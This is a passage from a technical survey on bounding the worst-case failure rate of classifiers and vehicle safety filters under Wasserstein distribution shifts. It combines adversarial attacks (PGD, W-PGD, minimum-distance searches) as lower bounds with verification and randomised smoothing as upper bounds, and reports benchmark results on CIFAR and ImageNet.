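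The square-root law helps explain the remaining gap of nine percentage points. The hull's perimeter is about 6 and the disk's area about 3.1, so the density of distances just inside the hull is about 2. A budget of 0.001 adds √(2 × 2 × 0.001), or 6.3 points, in the exact worst case and 2√(2 × 0.001), or 8.9 points, in the best single-radius bound. Using one radius therefore accounts for less than three of the nine points. Most of the rest comes from bounding the adversarial risk with high confidence from 500 points of unknown distribution. The same calculation gives a best radius of √(0.001/2) ≈ 0.022, close to the 0.023 they found by trial. With 2,000 points and a budget of 0.0001, their limit is 6.62%, and the shift across the hull's edge reaches 3.74%.

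Robust training can reduce the first term, as Campi and colleagues show with NASA flight data from a small remotely piloted aircraft. They use 1,350 measurements from 12 flights to predict a band for the aircraft's lift from two flight angles. Differences between flights can shift a measurement, but usually only within an ellipsoid around its original position. Ordinary training gives an upper bound of 12.0% on the share of measurements whose ellipsoids extend outside the band. Training on 15 altered copies of each measurement lowers this bound to 2.93% but widens the band by 18%.

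They don't convert these figures into a Wasserstein guarantee, but one could do so with the two-term bound. Its proof doesn't use the triangle inequality, so one can measure each move as a multiple of the ellipsoid's size and set R to 1. An average move of 0.05 times the ellipsoid's size would then add five percentage points to either limit.

### What several radii add

The bound from one radius r counts every uncertified input as a failure without using any of the adversary's budget. It then applies the full budget to the certified inputs, as if each were exactly r from failure. Using results at several radii corrects part of this double counting. The tester assigns each input the largest radius at which it is certified, then applies the nearest-first rule.

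For the ten inputs, using the radii 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 separately gives order-1 bounds of 40%, 40% and 42% on the failure probability. Together, the radii imply that one input may already fail, one is at least 0.2 from failure, one at least 0.3 and the other seven at least 0.5. In the worst case, moving the second and third inputs to failure uses 0.05 of the 0.06 budget, and the remaining 0.01 moves a fifth of another input's probability, so the combined bound is 32%.

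The result is exact because these radii equal the true distances. With radii of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.4, the separate bounds are 70%, 44% and 45%, and the combined bound is about 36%.

If U is known at every radius, the bound becomes

V_p(ε) ≤ inf over r > 0 of { ( ε^p + ∫₀^r p s^(p−1) U(s) ds ) / r^p }.

At order 1, the numerator is the budget plus the area under U up to r. Papers on certified robustness often plot certified accuracy, which is 1 − U(r), against the radius, and this plot is enough to evaluate the formula for a given budget. Suppose a classifier has a certified accuracy of 90% at radius zero, falling by five percentage points for each 0.1 of radius. For a budget of 0.01, the best single radius gives a worst-case failure rate of about 24%, and the whole curve gives 20%. The curve must come from one classifier, because a plot of the best of several classifiers at each radius doesn't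 describe any deployable system.

### Predicted sets for trajectories

Pantazis and Chong apply the theorem of Campi and colleagues, again at order 1, to their predicted sets. After a shift, the probability that a trajectory leaves these sets is at most the budget divided by R, plus an upper bound on the adversarial risk. They assume that the sampled trajectories are independent, that fitting the sets is a convex problem with a unique solution, and that a trajectory has zero probability of landing exactly on a set's boundary.

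In simulations of a two-variable system over 25 steps, they fitted the sets to 1,000 trajectories in each of five experiments. They tested the sets on 3,000 trajectories from a slightly different distribution, within a Wasserstein distance of 0.0243. For all three set shapes they tried, the share of trajectories that left the sets stayed below the theoretical limit. This is consistent with the theorem, but we learn little about how tight the limit is, because the test used one mild shift that was not chosen to push trajectories out of the sets.

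The limit depends heavily on R. With a budget of 0.0243, the second term is 5% if R is about 0.49 but 81% if R is 0.03, the largest change per coordinate in another of Pantazis and Chong's experiments. They warn that the second term can become large for bigger shifts unless the user adjusts R.

### A safety filter with a raised failure threshold

*Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the Wasserstein distance of order infinity in a safety filter for vehicles. The filter lets a fast controller drive as long as switching later to a cautious backup controller would still keep the vehicle safe. Each input consists of a sequence of disturbances and the estimated positions of obstacles. For each input, a simulated run produces a safety score H, which is negative if the vehicle enters the unsafe region or doesn't end in a region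 where the backup controller can keep it safe.

As with a classifier's score margin, dividing a positive score H by its Lipschitz constant L gives a certified radius. For an order-infinity budget of β, it follows that

worst-case failure rate ≤ probability under the nominal distribution that H ≤ Lβ.

The filter therefore simulates runs only from the nominal distribution and counts a run as a failure if its score is at most Lβ. It does this for several possible switching times and picks the latest one whose failure rate is acceptably low with the required confidence. For a simulated racing car, Cherenson and colleagues use L = 2 and β = 0.25, so a run that comes within half a metre of the track's edge counts as a failure.

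The guarantee assumes that the true disturbances lie within β of the nominal ones, that L is valid, and that the backup controller keeps the vehicle inside a known safe region with high probability. Cherenson and colleagues estimated L for the racing car from 100 recorded laps, which does not prove that it is valid. They also designed the backup controllers for the car and a simulated F-16 jet by hand and did not verify them. The results for these two vehicles therefore test a practical method rather than the full guarantee.

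The filter improved safety in all three simulations. With the filter, a simple steered vehicle avoided obstacles from 96% of 25 random starting points. The figures for four other methods ranged from 4% to 28%, although for two of these the count includes cases where the solver found no solution. With disturbances based on recorded driving data, the racing car completed 92% of its half laps instead of 76%, and its average speed fell by less than 1 m/s. The jet stayed safe in 88% of runs through a canyon instead of 40%.

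The guarantee covers each decision separately, and a run contains many decisions. When Cherenson and colleagues allowed the simple vehicle a failure probability of 50% per decision, only 12% of its runs were safe. They note that a guarantee for a whole run requires stricter limits over time, which makes the filter more cautious.

### Certifying a randomised model directly

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, certify the accuracy of a randomised model without using certified radii. They change each input at random before the model classifies it. Two similar inputs have overlapping distributions after this change, so the model has nearly the same chance of classifying each of them correctly.

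Let S(x) be the distribution of altered versions of x. The total variation between S(x) and S(x′) is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. Suppose that it is at most ψ(c(x, x′)), where ψ is an increasing concave function. Kumar and colleagues prove that under label-preserving transport with an order-1 budget of ε,

| accuracy before the shift − accuracy after it | ≤ ψ(ε).

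The proof uses a coupling that pairs inputs with the same label and moves them by at most ε on average. For each pair, the two chances of a correct answer differ by at most the total variation, which is at most ψ of the distance moved. Because ψ is concave, the average of ψ over all pairs is at most ψ of the average distance, which is at most ψ(ε).

For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate and Euclidean distance, ψ(ε) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies within ε/(2σ) of zero. At σ = 0.5, a budget of 0.06 can reduce accuracy by at most 4.8 percentage points. For small budgets, this bound is about 0.4ε/σ. It grows linearly in ε instead of as a square root because noise replaces a failure indicator that jumps from 0 to 1 with a failure probability that changes gradually.

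With distance density g = 1/2 near failure, a budget of 0.01 can add ten percentage points to the failure rate of a deterministic system. The same budget can add at most 0.8 points for a randomised system with σ = 0.5. This comparison leaves out the reduction in accuracy that the noise causes before any shift, and the certificate applies only if the deployed system also adds the noise.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer network and several kinds of change.

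- A colour shift multiplies the red, green and blue values by separate powers of two and then rescales the image so that its brightest value is 1. The distance is the Euclidean length of the three exponents, so doubling red and halving green is a move of √2.
- A hue shift rotates all the colours around the colour wheel by the same angle.
- A brightness and saturation shift changes both properties across the image. They add uniform noise of width a to the two exponents that control the change, for which ψ(ε) is the smaller of ε/a and 1.
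- Changes to individual pixels, including adversarial ones, use Euclidean distance and normal noise.

For the first three, applying two shifts in a row must be the same as applying one shift whose parameters are the sum of the two shifts' parameters. This property lets the random change absorb part of a real change.

For colour shifts, one version of the method has a certified accuracy of 87.1% at every budget. It keeps one randomly chosen colour channel and rescales the image, which cancels the effect of multiplying that channel by any number. For hue shifts, Kumar and colleagues use random rotations whose distribution stays the same if the image has already been rotated, so the certified accuracy doesn't depend on the budget. In both cases, the guarantee holds for shifts of any size because the randomised system removes the information that the shift changes.

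For pixel changes, they compared the certificate with an attack on an ordinary network that altered only the images needing small changes to be misclassified. The certified accuracy was well above the ordinary network's accuracy under attack. Computing a certificate for the whole distribution took about 25 seconds with 100,000 samples, and the certificate holds with 99.9% confidence.

The theorem bounds the difference in both directions, so it also applies when the measured data are the altered ones. Kumar and colleagues use it against "unlearnable" data, which an attacker has altered in the way Tao and colleagues study. They measure a randomised model's accuracy on altered validation images and subtract ψ(ε) to get a guaranteed minimum accuracy on clean ones. In their experiment the two accuracies were similar, but the noise reduced both substantially.

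### Shifts that the guarantees don't cover

If transport must preserve labels, the guarantee doesn't cover shifts that change the correct answers. Giving label changes a finite transport cost κ extends the guarantee to only a few such changes. With κ = 3, for example, changing 20% of the labels requires an order-1 budget of 0.6, ten times the budget in the ten-input example.

The guarantee also doesn't cover shifts larger than the budget. Campi and colleagues assume that the user knows a limit on the shift, and Cherenson and colleagues suggest treating the radius as a tuning parameter when the limit is unknown. A tuned radius may produce a useful controller, but the guarantee holds only if the shift stays within that radius, which nobody has established. A tester who has the certified radii can at least recompute the bound for other budgets.

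Finally, the metric may be a poor measure of the shift that actually occurs. Cullen and colleagues note that certificates for ordinary pixel distances are unlikely to cover rotations and translations. Rotating an image by a few degrees barely affects what a person sees, but it can change many pixels by large amounts and use up the budget. Under the colour-shift distance of Kumar and colleagues, the rotated image is infinitely far from the original, because no colour shift can produce it. Kumar and colleagues suggest weather, user preferences and facial expressions as harder cases for future work.

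The guarantee can still be useful if only a few inputs change in ways that the metric doesn't capture. Suppose at most 1% of pictures are rotated and the changes to the rest stay within the budget. The rotated pictures can raise the failure rate by at most one percentage point, so the tester can account for them by adding one point to the bound.

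## Attacks as upper bounds on the distance to failure

A certified radius bounds the distance to failure from below, and a failing input bounds it from above. If an input at distance u from x fails, then d(x) ≤ u, because d(x) is the distance from x to the closest failing input. This bound holds however the input was found, since anyone can run the system on it and check that it fails. Researchers call a search for failing inputs an attack, even when testers run it on their own systems.

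### An achievable failure rate

Let the attack distance u(x) be the distance from x to the closest failing input that a search has found. It is zero if x already fails and infinite if the search has found nothing. A tester can run the nearest-first allocation with u(x) in place of d(x). Every move then ends at a known failing input and uses its full length of the budget, so the resulting distribution lies in the ball and has the computed failure rate. The worst case can't be lower:

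V_p(ε) ≥ inf over r > 0 of { (ε/r)^p + E[ max(0, 1 − (u(X)/r)^p) ] }.

With attack distances, only the infimum over r gives a valid lower bound, because a badly chosen r gives a number above the rate that the allocation reaches. With certified radii, every r gives a valid upper bound.

For the ten inputs, the order-1 worst-case failure probability at a budget of 0.06 is 32%. If every attack distance is 50% too long, the lower bound on this probability computed from them is about 27%. If the search misses only the input at distance 0.2, the bound is 26%. If the search finds nothing for the six farthest inputs, the bound is still 32%, because the adversary would not have moved them.

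### Fixed-radius and minimum-distance attacks

Most robustness tests for image classifiers use a fixed radius. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, describes fixed-radius attacks as optimising a loss under a limit on the size of the change. The standard example is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in small steps that raise the loss and moves it back inside the allowed radius whenever a step takes it outside. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn: two automated versions of PGD with different losses, the Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack, and Square Attack, which uses random search.

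A fixed-radius attack is well suited to order infinity, where the worst-case rate is G(ε) and the share of inputs for which the attack finds a failure within ε is a lower bound on it. At finite orders, the same attack can miss most of the risk. In the ten-input example, none of the nine working inputs has a failing input within 0.06, so even a perfect attack at that radius finds no failures beyond the input that already fails. It gives a lower bound of 10%, while the worst-case rates are 32% at order 1 and 19% at order 2.

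Minimum-distance attacks look for the closest failing input instead. They minimise the size of the change to the input, subject to the constraint that the model misclassifies the result. Examples include DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attacks, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) and FAB. *AttackBench* points out that gradient descent can't solve this problem directly, because the constraint isn't differentiable. The problem is also harder than the fixed-radius one, since the attack has to find a failing input and then shorten the distance to it.

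One run of a minimum-distance attack gives results for every radius, since the share of inputs with u(x) ≤ r is a lower bound on G(r) for any r. A fixed-radius attack needs a separate run for each radius. *σ-zero* (2024), which measures distance as the number of changed input values, scores minimum-distance attacks at one fixed limit by discarding every altered input beyond it.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) uses minimum-distance attacks, alone and in ensembles, to estimate how robustness falls as the allowed change grows. It notes that each attack returns only an upper bound on the true distance to failure. The smallest of several upper bounds is still an upper bound, so combining attacks always gives a valid bound.

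An attack's settings also affect the distances it finds. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) argue in *HO-FMN* that many attacks overestimate robustness because they use fixed losses, optimisers, step-size schedules and default parameters. They made all of these adjustable in the FMN attack. On 12 robust models, the tuned attack found smaller input changes that cause errors.

### One search, step by step

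Le and colleagues' Algorithm 1 is a simple minimum-distance search for classifiers. It starts from a correctly classified image and works as follows.

1. Pick the wrong labels with the highest scores. Le and colleagues use the top 3 for CIFAR-10, 5 for CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and 10 for ImageNet.
2. For one of these labels, compute the gradient of its score minus the correct label's score. Move the image a distance η in the direction that raises this difference fastest. If distance is the largest change in any pixel value, this means adding η to every value with a positive gradient and subtracting η from every value with a negative one.
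3. Repeat up to 16 times, and stop as soon as the classifier gives any wrong answer.
4. Take the last correctly classified image and the first misclassified one, and test the image halfway between them. If it is misclassified, it replaces the misclassified end; otherwise it replaces the correct end. Repeat this bisection eight times and keep the misclassified end.
5. Do the same for the other chosen labels, and return the misclassified image closest to the original.

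Suppose that inputs are numbers, the system fails at 0.53 and above, and the search starts at 0 and moves up in steps of 0.2. The system works at 0.4 and fails at 0.6. Bisection then tests 0.5, 0.55, 0.525 and 0.5375, and the system fails at 0.55 and 0.5375. These four tests reduce the attack distance from 0.6 to 0.5375.

In many dimensions, bisection finds a point where the search path enters the failure region, but a closer failing input may lie in another direction. The step size η also limits how far the search can go. Le and colleagues set η to a quarter of the transport budget, so 16 steps reach at most four times the budget.

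The tester must also decide which altered inputs count. *Adversarial Frontiers* requires each altered image to remain a valid input. Le and colleagues allow any list of numbers as an input, and their pseudocode doesn't keep pixel values between 0 and 1. If only real image files count, the tester should restrict pixel values to that range, round them to values an image file can store, and then check that the classifier still fails. The check is needed because bisection ends so close to the boundary that rounding may restore the correct answer.

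### A gradient attack on the whole distribution

In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023), Bai, He, Jiang and Obłój introduced what was, to their knowledge, the first attack designed for a Wasserstein budget. Earlier papers had used Wasserstein budgets to motivate training methods but tested the trained networks with attacks at a fixed radius.

Bai and colleagues start from a smooth loss rather than distances to failure. For a short move of length t(x) in the best direction, the loss at x rises by about t(x) times the size of its gradient, written |g(x)|. The adversary therefore maximises E[t(X)|g(X)|] while keeping E[t(X)^p] at or below ε^p. For orders above 1, Hölder's inequality gives the solution

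t(x) = ε ( |g(x)| / Υ )^(q−1), where q = p/(p − 1) and Υ = ( E[|g(X)|^q] )^(1/q).

At order 2, each input moves a distance proportional to the size of its gradient. Suppose two equally likely inputs have gradients of size 1 and 3, and the budget ε is 0.06. Then Υ is √5, and the inputs move by about 0.027 and 0.080, which have a root mean square of 0.06. At order infinity, every input moves by ε.

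This solution is accurate only for small budgets, so the attack, called W-PGD, takes many small steps. After each step, it scales all the moves by a common factor to fit the budget and restricts pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. At order infinity, with distance measured by the largest pixel change, W-PGD becomes ordinary PGD.

The choice of loss matters greatly. Under an ordinary loss, an image that the classifier already gets wrong can still have a large gradient, and the attack uses budget to increase the loss on that image further. Bai and colleagues avoid this with a rectified loss. While the answer is correct, the loss is minus the gap between the two highest scores, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest. Once the answer is wrong, the loss is zero, and moving the image farther doesn't increase it.

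The attack was tested on CIFAR-10 against leading networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attacks. The table gives average accuracy, which is 100% minus the failure rate, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The budgets are 8/255 for the largest pixel change and 1/2 for Euclidean distance. DLR, the difference of logits ratio, is the loss before rectification.

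| Metric | AutoAttack, order infinity | Cross-entropy, order 2 | DLR, order 2 | Rectified DLR, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest pixel change | 57.66% | 61.32% | 79.00% | 45.46% |
| Euclidean distance | 75.78% | 74.62% | 78.69% | 61.69% |

The order-2 ball contains the order-infinity ball, so the true worst-case accuracy at order 2 can't exceed the accuracy AutoAttack reached. In the first row, the attacks with cross-entropy and DLR both ended above AutoAttack's 57.66%, so they missed shifts within their budget. Only the rectified loss produced the large drop that theory predicts.

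Networks with similar accuracy at order infinity can differ widely at order 2. Two networks in the tables of Bai and colleagues kept 51.56% and 51.06% of images correct at order infinity, but 29.66% and 42.91% at order 2. One explanation is that accuracy at order infinity depends only on how many images are within ε of failure, while accuracy at order 2 also depends on how far each image is from failure. The attack may also have worked better on one network than on the other.

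Another experiment compared W-PGD with a Carlini–Wagner attack on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images. The Carlini–Wagner attack found a failing input for every image, and the root mean square of the distances was 0.000711, less than a fifth of one brightness level. An order-2 adversary with this budget can therefore make all 1,000 images fail. With the same budget, W-PGD made 934 fail. W-PGD took about 50 minutes and the Carlini–Wagner attack about 4.5 hours, but W-PGD ran on a newer graphics processor.

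Bai and colleagues use the same first-order theory to estimate a lower limit on accuracy without running a long attack. For a batch of 100 images, AutoAttack took between 175 and 2,369 seconds, depending on the type of network, while their estimates took less than 1.5 seconds. The estimates rely on approximations that hold only for small budgets, so they aren't certificates. At order infinity with a budget of 8/255, the estimated lower limit for some networks was higher than the accuracy under AutoAttack.

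### Separating the search from the allocation

W-PGD decides where to move each image and how much of the budget to use on it in the same calculation. If the classifier still gets a moved image right, the budget used on that image adds nothing to the failure rate. Le and colleagues separate the two decisions in their Wasserstein distributional attacks.

The first stage uses one or more attacks, of any kind, to collect a set of candidates for each image. The set contains the original image, every altered image the attacks return, and the results of bisecting between the original and each failing image.

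In the second stage, a linear program allocates the probability. Let m_i be the probability of input i, and let w_ij be the amount sent from it to candidate j, which is c_ij away and has loss ℓ_ij. The program is to

maximise the sum of w_ij ℓ_ij, subject to w_ij ≥ 0, Σ_j w_ij = m_i for each input i, and Σ_ij w_ij c_ij^p ≤ ε^p.

If the loss is the failure indicator, only the closest failing candidate for each input matters, and the solution is the nearest-first allocation. The program also works with other losses, and Le and colleagues used it to compute the cross-entropy values in their comparison of model rankings.

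Gao and Kleywegt's limit of N + 1 points for N inputs also holds here. Besides nonnegativity of the weights, the program has N + 1 constraints, so some optimal solution has at most N + 1 positive weights. At order infinity, all of each input's weight moves to the worst candidate within ε of that input, so N points are enough.

The program finds the best allocation among the candidates that the search returns, so any gap between its failure rate and the true worst case comes from missing candidates or from candidates that are too far away.

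### Results on 18 networks

Le and colleagues tested ten networks on CIFAR-10, four on CIFAR-100 and four on ImageNet, all from RobustBench. They used all 10,000 test images from each CIFAR dataset and 5,000 validation images from ImageNet. They measured distance as the largest change in any pixel value. The budget was 8/255 for both CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

The paper compares Algorithm 1 with automated PGD (APGD) using cross-entropy, APGD using DLR, W-PGD, and a minimum-margin attack that optimises the gap between scores. These attacks ran at the transport budget and at four times that budget, followed by 12 bisections. AutoAttack ran on only three networks because it was so slow.

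One of those three is a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network that correctly classifies 84.59% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images. The table gives its accuracy after the linear program has processed each attack's candidates.

| Source of candidates | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order infinity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 12.89% | 25.19% | 58.54% | 4 min |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 19.97% | 36.42% | 58.39% | 5 min |
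| APGD, DLR | 24.80% | 40.59% | 57.58% | 5 min |
| Minimum-margin | 17.31% | 32.74% | 56.01% | 2 min |
| W-PGD | 18.39% | 31.42% | 62.28% | 5 min |
| AutoAttack | 18.93% | 34.96% | 55.54% | 104 min |

The lowest accuracy in each column gives the best lower bound on the worst-case failure rate. On these test images, the rate is at least 87.11% at order 1, 74.81% at order 2 and 44.46% at order infinity, compared with a nominal failure rate of 15.41%. Under these attacks, a network can get more than half of the images right when every change is at most 8/255, but only about an eighth when 8/255 limits the average change.

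The next table shows the results for each dataset, averaged over all the networks. Each cell lists the accuracy at order 1, the accuracy at order 2, and the average run time.

| Source of candidates | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 17.97%, 29.52% (21 min) | 2.80%, 9.08% (22 min) | 8.84%, 17.71% (48 min) |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 25.17%, 40.41% (56 min) | 6.16%, 20.63% (45 min) | 13.47%, 28.26% (35 min) |
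| APGD, DLR | 28.74%, 43.40% (57 min) | 8.47%, 23.11% (45 min) | 15.74%, 30.71% (36 min) |
| Minimum-margin | 22.43%, 36.91% (25 min) | 2.43%, 13.53% (19 min) | 11.42%, 24.49% (19 min) |
| W-PGD | 21.67%, 33.63% (49 min) | 3.87%, 14.21% (44 min) | 13.53%, 25.06% (73 min) |

Algorithm 1 gave the lowest average accuracy in five of the six comparisons. The exception was CIFAR-100 at order 1, where the minimum-margin attack was slightly better. At order 2, Algorithm 1's averages were four to seven percentage points below those of the next-best attack. It was also best on every network at that order, except for a tie on one not specially trained to resist attacks, where every method reduced accuracy to 0%.

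Much of the improvement came from steps that any attack could use. For the four other attacks in the table, adding bisection lowered the average accuracy by 3 to 20 percentage points at orders 1 and 2. At order infinity, shortening a move that is already within ε gains nothing, so bisection made almost no difference, except for a drop of one or two points with W-PGD. On the three ResNet-18 networks, accuracy at order 2 was 46.71%, 14.52% and 15.26% under W-PGD alone, and 31.42%, 8.14% and 8.29% with extra candidates and the linear program added.

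The evaluation doesn't establish that Algorithm 1 is the best minimum-distance search available. Le and colleagues name DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner, DDN and FMN as possible sources of candidates but didn't include them in the comparison, and they tested FAB only as part of AutoAttack. They also mention, but didn't test, a 2026 attack by Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos designed for order-1 budgets.

### What a failed search leaves open

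An input may be close to failure even if an attack finds nothing. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18's accuracy at order infinity was three percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under Algorithm 1. Algorithm 1 had therefore missed a failing input within 8/255 for at least 300 test images, and nothing in its output would have shown this.

Searches can fail because they take too few steps, target only a few wrong labels or stop at a point where the gradient gives no useful direction. Even a search that finds the maximum of its loss can fail if the loss is the wrong one. Le and colleagues cite a proof by Robey and colleagues (2024) that the image with the highest cross-entropy within the allowed radius may be classified correctly even when a misclassified image exists there.

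More computing time can raise the lower bound on the failure rate but can't show how close that bound is to the true worst case. Ruling out nearer failures requires verification.

### Why the best attack depends on the order

AutoAttack gave the lowest accuracy at order infinity on all three networks where Le and colleagues ran it, but not at order 1 or 2. At order infinity, a failure counts only if it is within ε of the original input, and finding a closer one doesn't help. At finite orders, finding a closer failure leaves more of the budget for moving other inputs, and failures beyond ε are also useful.

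Suppose the budget for the ten inputs is 0.5. Attack A finds a failing input for each of the three working inputs that are within 0.5 of a failure, but always at a distance of exactly 0.5, and finds none for the other working inputs. Attack B finds a failing input for every working input, but always at a distance 10% longer than the true distance to failure.

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order infinity |
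|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from attack A | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Lower bound from attack B | 71% | 60% | 30% |
| True worst-case failure rate | 73.5% | 62% | 40% |

Attack A matches the true failure rate at order infinity but is inaccurate at the other two orders. Attack B is close to the true rate at those two orders, but at order infinity it misses the input at distance 0.5 because the nearest failure it finds for that input is at 0.55.

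Le and colleagues reduced this handicap for the fixed-radius attacks by also running them at four times the budget and bisecting the results. The ranking still changed with the order. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, the minimum-margin attack reduced accuracy to 73.82% at order infinity, compared with 76.05% for Algorithm 1. At order 2, the minimum-margin attack reduced accuracy to 50.70% and Algorithm 1 reduced it to 42.57%.

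At order 1, finding some failing input for every image can matter more than finding the closest one. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, W-PGD reduced accuracy to 0.00%, so it found a failing input for every image at an average distance within the budget of 8/255. Algorithm 1 reduced accuracy only to 2.03%, although it did better than W-PGD at order 2. It probably had budget left but no failing inputs for the remaining images, since it can't search beyond four times the budget. W-PGD can move a single image farther than that if others move less.

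A tester who wants bounds at several orders can put the candidates from all the attacks into one linear program. Extra candidates cannot lower the failure rate the program finds, so at every order the combined bound is at least as good as the best bound from any single attack.

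## Verification as a lower bound, and the resulting bracket

Verification can rule out nearer failures that an attack may have missed. Given an input and a radius, a verifier proves that no failing input lies within that radius, returns a failing input, or runs out of time. Each proof gives a certified radius, and the certified radii together give an upper limit on the worst-case failure rate, complementing the lower limit from attacks.

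### Complete search

For a classifier, proving that an input is safe within radius r means proving that the score margin stays positive everywhere in that ball. This problem is in general NP-hard for neural networks (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025, *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*). The difficulty comes from the ReLU units. Without them, the margin would be a linear function, whose minimum over a ball has a simple formula.

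Mixed-integer programming describes each bend exactly. Let z be the number that enters a ReLU unit and y = max(0, z) the number that leaves it, and suppose that z stays between l < 0 and u > 0 for all inputs in the ball. Add a variable a that can only be 0 or 1, with the constraints

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

The constraints force y = z when a is 1 and y = 0 when a is 0. The rest of the network is linear, so a general-purpose solver can search for the lowest margin. It can also minimise the distance to x among inputs with a margin of zero or less, which gives d(x) directly.

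The search is complete, meaning it always finds the answer if it runs long enough. But k units that can switch on or off within the ball allow up to 2^k combinations, and a solver has to rule out all of them. A smaller ball usually leaves fewer such units, so smaller radii are easier to verify. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, uses this method only for smaller networks.

### Bounds carried through the layers

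Bound propagation takes much less computation. It computes bounds on each layer's values from the bounds on the previous layer, and ends with a lower bound on the margin. If that bound is positive, the input is safe.

Take a network with one input x, which starts at 0 and may move by up to r. Its two hidden units are h₁ = max(0, 1 + x) and h₂ = max(0, x), and its margin is h₁ − 2h₂. The margin reaches zero at x = 1 and x = −1, so the true distance to failure is 1.

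The simplest version tracks only an interval for each unit. For r = 0.8, h₁ lies between 0.2 and 1.8 and h₂ between 0 and 0.8. The resulting lower bound on the margin is 0.2 − 1.6 = −1.4, which is negative and so does not certify the input. This calculation combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, although no single x produces both. Intervals can certify this input only for radii below 1/3.

Linear bound propagation bounds each hidden unit by linear functions of x. For r up to 1, h₁ equals 1 + x exactly, and h₂ is at most (x + r)/2. The margin is therefore at least 1 + x − (x + r) = 1 − r, which is positive for every radius below 1, so the method recovers the full distance in this example. In a deep network, the linear bounds introduce errors that accumulate through the layers, and the certified radius is usually smaller than the true distance.

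Branch and bound reduces the error by splitting the problem into cases. If a unit's input can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, the line above the ReLU is too high by up to 0.5. Treating negative and positive inputs separately makes both cases exact, but leaves two problems to solve instead of one. The verifier discards the cases it can prove and keeps splitting the rest until it has proved them all or found a failing input. α,β-CROWN does this on graphics processors and adjusts the slopes of its lines by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds.

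Results from VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, suggest how much splitting adds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties, while SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then bound propagation without splitting, proved 544. This comparison exaggerates the effect of splitting, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and some test sets leave out properties that plain bound propagation can prove. On a malware classifier, SuperSimple settled 149 of 150 cases.

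### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

Dividing the margin by its Lipschitz constant gives a certified radius, but for an ordinary network the constant is hard to compute and easy to overestimate. Some researchers therefore design networks with a known bound on the constant. If no layer's weight matrix lengthens any vector, each layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and so does the whole network, because ReLU units don't increase distances either.

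If the vector of scores has Lipschitz constant L in Euclidean distance, the difference between any two scores has Lipschitz constant at most √2 L. An input with margin m is therefore at least m/(√2 L) from failure. For L = 1 and a margin of 0.5, this lower bound is about 0.35.

Every correctly classified input with a positive margin has a certificate, which takes one ordinary run of the network to compute. The drawback is that the constraint imposed during training limits how sharply the network's scores can change.

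### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing obtains a similar property from almost any classifier by adding noise. The smoothed classifier adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs the original classifier on many noisy copies, and returns the most frequent answer. Let p_A be the probability of the most likely answer under the noise and p_B that of the runner-up. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, give the certified Euclidean radius, which they credit to Cohen and colleagues, as

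(σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

Moving the input a distance t moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by t. Of all regions that contain a share p_A of the cloud, a half-space on the side the cloud moves away from loses the most. Its share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − t/σ). By the same argument, the runner-up's share rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + t/σ). The most likely answer stays ahead at least until these two bounds are equal, which happens at the radius in the formula. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, the radius is about 0.73.

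Nobody can compute p_A and p_B exactly for a large network, so the tester uses confidence limits estimated from samples. The radius then holds only with a stated confidence, and the number of samples limits how large it can be. Suppose σ = 0.5, the tester accepts a risk of 0.001 per input and replaces p_B with its upper limit 1 − p_A, and every sample gives the correct answer. The largest possible radius is then 0.75 with 100 samples, 1.60 with 10,000, and 2.17 with a million.

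Using separate limits for p_A and p_B can give a larger radius, but the tester must split the risk α among several estimates. Delattre and colleagues divide α by the number of classes, which makes the limits much looser for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They give a counterexample showing that if α is divided by only two, as in earlier work, the stated confidence level can fail to hold. They also propose a method that groups unlikely classes together and divides α by the number of groups.

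We can still use these certificates to bound the worst-case failure rate. If each has at most a 0.001 chance of being invalid, the invalid ones cover at most 0.1% of the probability on average. Counting all of it as failure would raise the bound by at most 0.1 percentage points.

The radius applies only to the smoothed classifier, so certifying that classifier proves nothing about a system that deploys the original. The attack distances that give the bracket's upper bound must also come from attacks on the smoothed classifier.

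Marzari and colleagues use sampling to estimate the range of values in each hidden unit of an ordinary network. These ranges are narrower than those from worst-case analysis and give certified radii up to 3.62 times as large, with a stated confidence of at least 99%. The method relies on extreme value theory, which estimates how far a true maximum may lie beyond the largest sampled value. The samples may miss a failing input, and an adversary needs only one, so a tester should report a bound from these radii separately from one based on proofs.

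### Binary search and timeouts

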